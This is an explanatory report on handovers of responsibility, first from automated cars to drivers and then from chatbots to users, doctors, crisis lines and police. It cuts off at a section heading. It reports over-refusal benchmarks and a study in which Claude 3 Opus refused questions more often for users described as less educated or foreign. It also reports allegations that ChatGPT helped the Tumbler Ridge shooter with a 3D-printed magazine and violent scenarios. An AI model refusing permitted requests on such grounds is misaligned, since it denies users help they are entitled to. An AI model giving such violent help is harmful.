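A robotaxi that needs help can stop and wait for a remote assistant, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. A car with someone in the driver's seat can hand control to that person instead, but at motorway speed they have only seconds to respond. Who is to blame for a crash in those seconds depends largely on what the person was supposed to be doing before the handover.

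With driver assistance, or level 2 automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The driver must be ready to step in at any moment, with or without a warning. With conditional automation, or level 3, the driver can stop watching. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* explains that drivers may do other things, but must take over if the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

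Only conditional automation hands control back to the driver, who has a deadline for taking over. A driver-assistance system may give no sign that anything is wrong, so the driver also has to spot the cases it should have declined. Supervising such a system may be no less tiring than ordinary driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partially automated and ordinary driving. They note that earlier studies disagree about whether drivers look away from the road more often with partial automation.

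### How long a takeover takes

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars, drivers averaged only 1.14 seconds, probably because they were trained test drivers who were already watching the road.

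At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in 2.72 seconds. To give a 10-second warning without slowing down, it has to detect the problem 361 metres ahead.

Average takeover times also understate how long some drivers need. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are usually skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. After taking over, the driver still needs time to brake or change lanes. In one experiment they cite, four seconds was the shortest margin that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. The table shows the possible effect for a hypothetical group of drivers whose takeover times average 2.72 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, a typical skewed curve, with a spread of 0.6 on the log scale.

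| Length of warning | Drivers who give no input in time | Drivers with less than 4 seconds left after their first input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9% | 91% |
| 7 seconds | 3% | 32% |
| 10 seconds | 0.7% | 5% |
| 15 seconds | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Experiments commonly allow seven seconds. Although that is well above the average of 2.72 seconds, almost a third of these drivers would have too little time left to act. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. Recommendations in the studies they reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds.

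Distraction slows takeovers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* reports a simulator experiment with 20 people, who were ready to drive after a 4.5-second transition. Those using their phones were the least aware of what was happening around them. The appeal of conditional automation is that people can do something else, so its makers should plan for distracted drivers.

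A clear request to take over helps drivers respond faster. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to takeover times 64.7% shorter, and each extra second of warning to a takeover time 1.8% longer. At that rate, ten more seconds of warning would slow an average driver by only about half a second, so almost all of the extra time would be usable.

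Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may treat a very early request to take control as a false alarm and ignore it. They suggest that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer. This would probably work better than a fixed warning time, but the car would have to assess the driver's state correctly as well as the road.

### The moral crumple zone and the crash in Tempe

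In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named a pattern she saw in accounts of accidents involving automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a crash and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its summary of her work that this can happen by accident or by design. The concept is similar to a liability sink but includes moral blame, such as how newspapers and the public judge the person.

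Commentators soon applied the term to a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the safety driver. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road the whole time, so she was in the same position as someone using driver assistance.

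The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The car was travelling at about 40 mph and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her, when it was some 3.5 metres away. Drivers take, on average, more than ten times as long to take back control.

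Vasquez was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's thin oversight of testing.

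Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family and stopped testing on public roads for several months. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

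An Observer column reposted in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* compares Vasquez to the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of the Air France plane that Elish discusses, who all had limited control over an automated system. The comparison is only partly fair, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and several seconds in which she could have seen Herzberg, and looking at a phone is harder to excuse than misreading a confusing control panel. But Uber chose to leave one person alone in the car with the dull job of watching software that rarely failed, and its managers knew or should have known that people do this badly.

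Elish's concept fits the prosecutions much better than the investigation. The NTSB spread responsibility widely, and Vasquez's guilty plea didn't save Uber's programme, but she was the only person convicted.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury split the blame more evenly in a civil case over Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

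Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to supervise it throughout, and no formal handover took place. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. The case is therefore about whether a maker shares the blame when a driver supervises badly. It is weak evidence of how a court would treat a car that asked its driver to take over.

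In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million in compensation for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million. The punitive damages were almost five times that share, so they account for most of the verdict's effect on other makers.

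In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla. The company had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). As of August 2026, its appeal was pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Tesla has a good deal of support on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in July urging reversal. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to imposing a duty on carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied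 that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall from $243 million to about $170 million.

The Chamber has a point that a company can't easily predict which extra safeguards a jury will expect. But if the driver always bore the full blame, carmakers would have much less reason to check whether drivers were watching the road. Probably no one else would pay for those checks, since the people standing beside the SUV had no say in what Tesla sold.

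Driver assistance can also hand back control too late for the driver to react. In 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of about eight seconds.

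The finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could blame the driver, as some critics inferred, because a system might also switch off when it finally detects a situation it can't handle. But the state of the system at impact is a bad test of responsibility. A count of crashes with Autopilot still on would have missed many of these, and the drivers received control too late for almost anyone to use it. They had, however, been responsible for watching the road during the previous eight seconds.

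*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal crash, avoiding a jury trial. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had let the claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Because the case settled on confidential terms, other carmakers can't learn from it how much a court would have blamed the driver.

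Drivers can also override the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a separate crash in Texas, where investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. A carmaker has a stronger defence in such a case, because the driver took control rather than being handed it.

### Britain's transition demand

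The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a much more detailed answer for cars that drive themselves. A car passes its "self-driving test" only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road in order to step in immediately. Autopilot, the system McGee used, needs constant supervision, so it would fail the test and the Act would not have protected him.

For each car that passes, a company or individual must become the "authorised self-driving entity". This entity is generally responsible for keeping the car up to the test's standard, and must have a good reputation, enough money and the necessary competence. The government's authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the self-driving feature may operate.

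Under Part 2 of the Act, UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a driver who switches on an authorised feature becomes the "user-in-charge". She can still take control, but she is not driving and is not criminally liable for how the car drives. She remains responsible for other things, such as unpaid tolls or being drunk. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, she must stay awake and in the driving seat. She may watch the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when she has to take over, but she may not use a mobile phone.

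If the car needs her to drive, it issues a "transition demand", which starts a countdown called the transition period. The Act requires the government to make rules so that, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough for her to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
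- it alerts her again when the period ends
- it copes safely if she still hasn't responded.

Her immunity normally lasts until the period ends. It can also cover an offence after she takes over, if the offence results from something the car did earlier and she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

| Time after the demand | Event | Does the user-in-charge have immunity? |
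|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car is still driving itself and runs a red light | Yes |
| 8 seconds | She takes over and hits a car that the system had steered towards | Yes, unless her own driving was careless |
| 12 seconds | She hasn't responded, and the car stops safely where stopping is illegal | No |
| 12 seconds | She hasn't responded, and the car fails to cope safely and swerves into the next lane | Yes |

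The last row matters most for blame. A sleeping or distracted driver loses her immunity for most purposes, but she isn't responsible if the car itself fails to cope when she doesn't respond. This is close to the opposite of Tempe, where the company relied on one person's attention and had no adequate plan for when it lapsed.

In court, she must still prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. If the period had ended, she needs only enough evidence to raise the possibility that the car failed to cope safely, and prosecutors must then disprove that beyond reasonable doubt. The records will usually be in the car's computer, so she may depend on data that the company holds.

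The government can issue the company with a compliance notice after a traffic infraction, and can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the company doesn't simply take over the driver's criminal liability for each offence. A company or person who gives false safety information or withholds required safety information commits a crime, and individuals face up to 5 years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consent to the offence can also be guilty.

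If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The person in the driver's seat may also be able to claim for their own injuries.

### Rules that are still unfinished

No British driver can rely on the immunity yet, because the government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*, published in June 2026, put a draft out for consultation, but the draft expressly leaves out handing control back to the user. The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* forecasts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

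A separate call for evidence, which closed on 5 March 2026, did cover handovers. The government had not yet published a response when Simmons & Simmons wrote *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Another consultation was due in the second half of the year, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*. The UK government's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme government response* (2026) announced the first detailed regulations, which cover passenger services such as self-driving taxis and were laid before Parliament in April.

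The length of the transition period is undecided. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least 10 seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A newer UN regulation on automated driving, which could take effect in early 2027, sets no minimum in its draft and leaves makers to justify their choice. That would allow the adaptive warnings that Liang and colleagues favour, but it could also let a maker justify a short transition period.

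### Germany and Mercedes-Benz

Germany has allowed conditional automation since it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The driver may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system requests it. She must also take over if she realizes, or obviously should realize, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system requests a takeover.

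The second duty exposes a German driver to more potential blame than a British user-in-charge. Suppose heavy snow begins and the car issues no takeover request. A prosecutor or a victim's lawyer could argue that the snow was obvious even to a driver watching a film. The rule is sensible as a last safeguard, but it makes the driver partly responsible again for detecting hard cases.

Victims in Germany can normally claim from the car's registered keeper, and in practice the keeper's insurer, without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

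Mercedes-Benz began selling its conditional system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. The company has said it accepts responsibility if the system causes a crash while driving and the customer is using it properly. As with the eye-screening company's similar promise, it is less clear who would pay if the handover went wrong, for example if the driver took over a second too late.

Drive Pilot at first worked only on suitable stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, a limit Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h in Germany. A car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds at the lower speed and 264 metres at the higher one, so a low limit makes it much easier to give the driver adequate warning. These restrictions also reduce coverage, because the human drives the rest of the journey. A maker that expects to pay for its system's mistakes has good reason to start with easy roads.

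### Which rule rewards fewer handovers and longer warnings

A manufacturer can reduce its liability by improving the system, giving drivers more time to take over, or handing control back just before trouble starts. A good liability rule should discourage the last option.

Suppose a fleet issues 100,000 takeover requests a year to drivers like those in the earlier table, and 1 in 100 missed takeovers ends in a crash that does $1 million of damage. With a 7-second warning, drivers miss about 3,000 requests and crash 30 times. With a 10-second warning, they miss about 700 and crash 7 times, so the longer warning prevents $23 million of damage.

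If the law puts all the blame on the driver, the maker saves nothing in damages by providing those three seconds. If the maker pays a third, as Tesla's share of the compensation in Benavides would suggest, it should spend up to about $7.6 million on them. If it pays for every missed takeover, it should spend up to the full $23 million. Halving the number of takeover requests would also halve the crashes, so a maker that pays damages would also save on them by building a system that hands over control less often.

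By this measure, the British rule that a car must cope safely with a driver who doesn't respond is the best of these. It keeps the maker responsible for the most dangerous kind of failed handover, even if the driver didn't answer an alarm. But the rule assigns criminal blame more firmly than financial liability, because an insurer must still show negligence or a defect to recover what it paid. A short transition period would also end the driver's immunity sooner, so the government would do better to set a minimum length than to leave it entirely to makers.

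The American approach can produce very large payments, but they arrive years after the crash and depend on a jury. It gives makers of driver assistance a reason to monitor drivers and choose less exaggerated names for their systems, but it provides little guidance on how a handover should work. German drivers' duty to notice obvious problems probably weakens the incentive for makers somewhat, because a maker can argue that the driver should have acted before any request to take over. Mercedes's promise strengthens it, as long as Mercedes keeps the promise and customers can enforce it.

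None of these rules directly penalises a maker whose car hands over too often. A driver who gets a request every few minutes may stop using the system or stop taking the requests seriously, but the maker breaks no rule if each warning is long enough. The data to fix this may soon exist, because the Law Commissions, which advised on the British Act, recommended that cars record the time and place of every transition demand. A regulator could use those records to publish the number of demands per 1,000 kilometres and the share that drivers missed, and could restrict a system to easier roads if either figure rose.

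## Chatbots that refuse, refer or report their users

When a chatbot declines a request, it is often unclear who should handle the request, whereas a driver who gets control back from a car knows that she must now drive. If the chatbot simply refuses, the user has to manage alone or ask elsewhere. It may instead refer the user to a crisis line or a doctor, who then have another person to help. The company can also send the conversation to its own reviewers, who may report the user to the police.

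### Refusals and the users who get them

Over-refusal means declining a request that was safe to answer, often because it contains an alarming word. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built a test called XSTest from 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts a model declines. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe ones. Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Newer models refuse far fewer prompts this simple, but the trade-off remains. On OR-Bench, a 2024 test with 80,000 prompts, models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

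Such tests usually give the model no information about who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 hardly refused any questions, whichever biography they were given.

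The questions were the same for every user, so the biography couldn't have changed whether the model knew the answer. In some refusals, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. It also declined to discuss topics such as nuclear power and female health with less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions for others. Chow's rule would have the model abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, but Claude seems to have abstained partly because of who was asking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings taught Claude not to risk misleading people who seemed unable to check an answer.

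All three models are long out of date, and the biographies were often caricatures that few real users would type. But chatbots now retain details from earlier conversations, which can include a user's schooling or origin even if the user never types a biography.

Some companies now deliberately vary refusals by user. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give users it believes are under 18 less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) also describes this change. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company relies on an age prediction system and has not promised to publish the system's error rate. Stricter answers for teenagers are easy to defend, but adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers also receive them.

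Much less is known about what users do after a refusal. Benchmarks end at the refusal, so they don't show whether the user gives up, rewords the question, tries another chatbot or finds the answer with a search engine. A user whose harmless request is refused loses some time or goes without help. Refusing a dangerous request prevents harm only if the user doesn't get the same help elsewhere. The person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, discussed below, had a second ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI had banned.

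### Referrals to doctors and crisis lines

A chatbot that refers a user has to judge how urgent the problem is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on 60 medical scenarios that doctors had written, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary. It handled textbook cases such as strokes well, but told some patients with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two. It also recommended too much care in about 65% of the non-urgent cases.

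Both kinds of error can be common at once. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their symptoms, and 20 have an emergency while 600 could safely stay at home. At those rates, about 10 of the 20 would wait too long for care, and 390 of the 600 would seek care they didn't need. The scenarios included deliberately difficult cases, so rates among ordinary users may be lower. But needless referrals would probably still outnumber missed emergencies, because emergencies are rare.

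A chatbot's performance on written scenarios also overstates how much it helps people. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Tested alone, the chatbots chose the right level of care 56% of the time. Participants who used them chose it at most 44% of the time, no better than those who relied on whatever they would normally use at home. Chatbot users often left out important details or misunderstood the advice. The study tested older models such as GPT-4o, but a better model would still depend on what the user tells it.

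Chatbots usually refer people in a mental health crisis by showing a message with a helpline number. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message more reliably when a patient with suicidal thoughts mentioned no method than when they described one. A clinician would want nearly the reverse, since a specific plan usually signals greater danger.

Chatbots could refer a very large number of people to crisis lines. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. At the 2025 rate, about 1.35 million of them would have such conversations each week. If one in ten contacted a crisis line, that would be 135,000 contacts a week worldwide. The American line, 988, averaged about 106,000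 calls, texts and chats a week in its first three years. The comparison doesn't show that chatbots have increased demand, because many users ignore the referral and others would have called anyway. To measure the effect, crisis lines would have to ask callers how they found the number.

Family and friends can also receive these cases. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It also planned to let adults choose a trusted contact. A friend who agrees to be a contact takes on the role voluntarily, unlike the San Francisco firefighters who had to deal with stalled robotaxis, but she may have no idea what to do when a notification arrives.

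### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts customer-service bots. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and, from July 2027, must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar referral duty since November 2025, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

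The duty ensures that users see a helpline number, but it gives operators little reason to avoid needless referrals. A missed referral could lead to a lawsuit, while a needless one costs the company almost nothing. An operator could therefore show the message whenever a user mentions death, even if the user is a novelist or a grieving widow. Users who see it too often may stop reading it, just as drivers may ignore takeover requests that come very early. The annual count will record how often companies refer users to helplines, but not whether the helplines answered their calls.

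The Government of Canada has proposed something similar in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, which would require chatbot services to take emergency measures in crisis situations. Under section 51, a service would have to refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to an appropriate crisis service. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* criticizes the bill for not explaining what counts as appropriate, and suggests that the police might. That reading is uncertain, but a user who discloses suicidal thoughts has good reason to want to know whether a counsellor or a police officer will respond.

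### What OpenAI decided about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school, wounded more than two dozen other people, and killed herself.

An automated system at OpenAI had detected her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, according to a letter from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they found no "credible and imminent planning". Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the system flagged her conversations several times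 and that employees debated whether to contact the police.

The software escalated the case as it should have, so a better detector would not have helped much. The outcome depended on people's decision about whether the case met the threshold for calling the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The company can now judge that an attack may be imminent even if the user has not discussed its target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the June account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It had found Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police released her name.

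The letter dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. If OpenAI had relaxed the criteria before the attack, a review of old cases could have caught the June account in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked in March for such a review of every message flagged in the past year. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* reports that Solomon said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm the agreement to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

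In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports.

### The lawsuits and AB 316

Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI and Altman in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September 2026, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP" (the Royal Canadian Mounted Police) could have prevented the attack, according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

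The province claims that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter mentions no such disagreement. The province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations. It is thus trying to shift some of the public's burden back to the company. It does not have the chat history, which OpenAI has refused to share, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

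A 90-page amended complaint from December 2026 adds claims about what ChatGPT wrote. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports the allegations that the chatbot helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate mass-shooting scenarios. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* also covers the complaint. If a court accepts these claims, the case will be as much about answers ChatGPT should have refused to give as about the phone call that was not made.

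California's AB 316 could matter here. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore couldn't escape liability by arguing that ChatGPT wrote the scenarios on its own. It could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, that ChatGPT didn't cause it, or that others were at fault. A court may also have to decide whether AB 316 covers conversations from 2025, and whether Canadian law applies instead. AB 316 has little bearing on the decision not to call the police, because people made that decision.

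Causation may be the hardest part of the province's case. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have led the police to act differently, or they might only have added it to a file they already had.

### What a duty to warn would require

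American law generally doesn't require people to warn strangers about a dangerous person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case. A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

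California later narrowed the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet that duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

Before extending this to chatbots, a court would have to find that the company's relationship with its users resembles a therapist's with her patients. Some users do confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, but a therapist knows her patient, can ask follow-up questions and is trained to assess danger. OpenAI's reviewers read text from someone they have never met, who may be writing fiction. The requirement of an identifiable victim could also exclude many threats, such as one against an unnamed school.

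A workable duty would have to specify how certain the company must be, how quickly it must act, whom it must call in each country, and what must happen after the call. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist did escalate the case to the police, but the handoff failed.

### More reports, more false alarms

Planned attacks are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag people who pose no threat. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 900 million users plan an attack in a given year, and an automated system flags 90 of them along with one in 1,000 other users, or about 900,000 people. Reviewers then decide whom to report. The table compares strict criteria, under which they report 1% of the harmless users who were flagged, with looser criteria, under which they report 5%.

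| | Strict criteria | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 81 | 86 |
| Harmless users reported | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Harmless users reported per planner | 111 | 523 |

Under the looser criteria, the police receive reports on 5 more planners and 36,000 more harmless people. If each report takes four hours to check, the police need another 144,000 hours, roughly the yearly work of 80 officers. OpenAI loses almost nothing by sending a report and may avoid a lawsuit. A strong duty to warn would therefore encourage it to report doubtful cases and leave the police to investigate them.

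If each of those five people would otherwise have killed eight others, many would still accept 7,200 unnecessary police checks for each attack prevented. The checks would be much harder to justify if the police couldn't recognise the five among 45,000, or if officers arrived armed at the homes of people in distress.

OpenAI's real criteria are far stricter than either invented set. It made just over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about 800 a year at that rate. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing what share of the referrals turned out to involve real threats.

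One of the two cases OpenAI cited in support shows how difficult that judgement can be. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had spent nearly two months telling ChatGPT he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son and other people. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a version of a BBC report, says police arrested him on 19 June because they believed he meant to kill the boy by the next day. Police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose.

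The man spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged when he was released. He must wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. A police chief said that everything the company reported had proved correct. The man's lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot, and complained that OpenAI had supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to examine whole conversations. The referral may have saved a child's life, and it's hard to blame the police for acting. But if the man was never going to kill his son, he spent nearly two months in jail because of a false alarm.

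### The privacy objection

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lower reporting thresholds. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that they would encourage companies to monitor what people write in private and could subject innocent users to police investigations. The same logic would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require companies to publish their escalation rules and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year.

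OpenAI already monitors these conversations. Its staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages and considered them serious enough for a ban, so calling the police would have disclosed more but required no new surveillance. This is a convincing argument for reporting cases that reviewers have already escalated. It is a weaker argument for a general duty to report, because a company that is liable for every threat it should have noticed has reason to search more conversations and keep them longer. People with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them, which would remove some chances to calm them down or direct them to help.

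Canada's Bill C-34 is closer to Geist's position than the public anger after the shooting might suggest. Ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its practices, according to The Logic. But under section 58, as The Epoch Times describes it, a chatbot service would only have to disclose any criteria it has for alerting the police about a risk of death or serious injury. The new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and fines could reach C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to GALA. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports.

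The bill was at second reading in the House of Commons in August 2026. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals by country, so Canadians may still not learn how many of their conversations reach the police.

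## How to test an abstention policy when conditions change

An abstention policy that works in a pilot can fail after a software update, a storm or a change in the people it serves. The system may fail silently, reporting high confidence while it gets more cases wrong, so that it declines too few. It may also decline far more cases than people can handle, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

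In the earlier invented example, the system kept 9,000 cases, made 200 errors on them and left 83 hours of work for reviewers. In a silent failure, it might still decline 1,000 cases but make 600 errors on the rest. In a flood, it might decline 5,000 cases and leave 417 hours of work. A flood is easier to detect because reviewers can see the queue grow, whereas someone would have to check the kept cases to find a silent failure.

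### When confidence stops tracking errors

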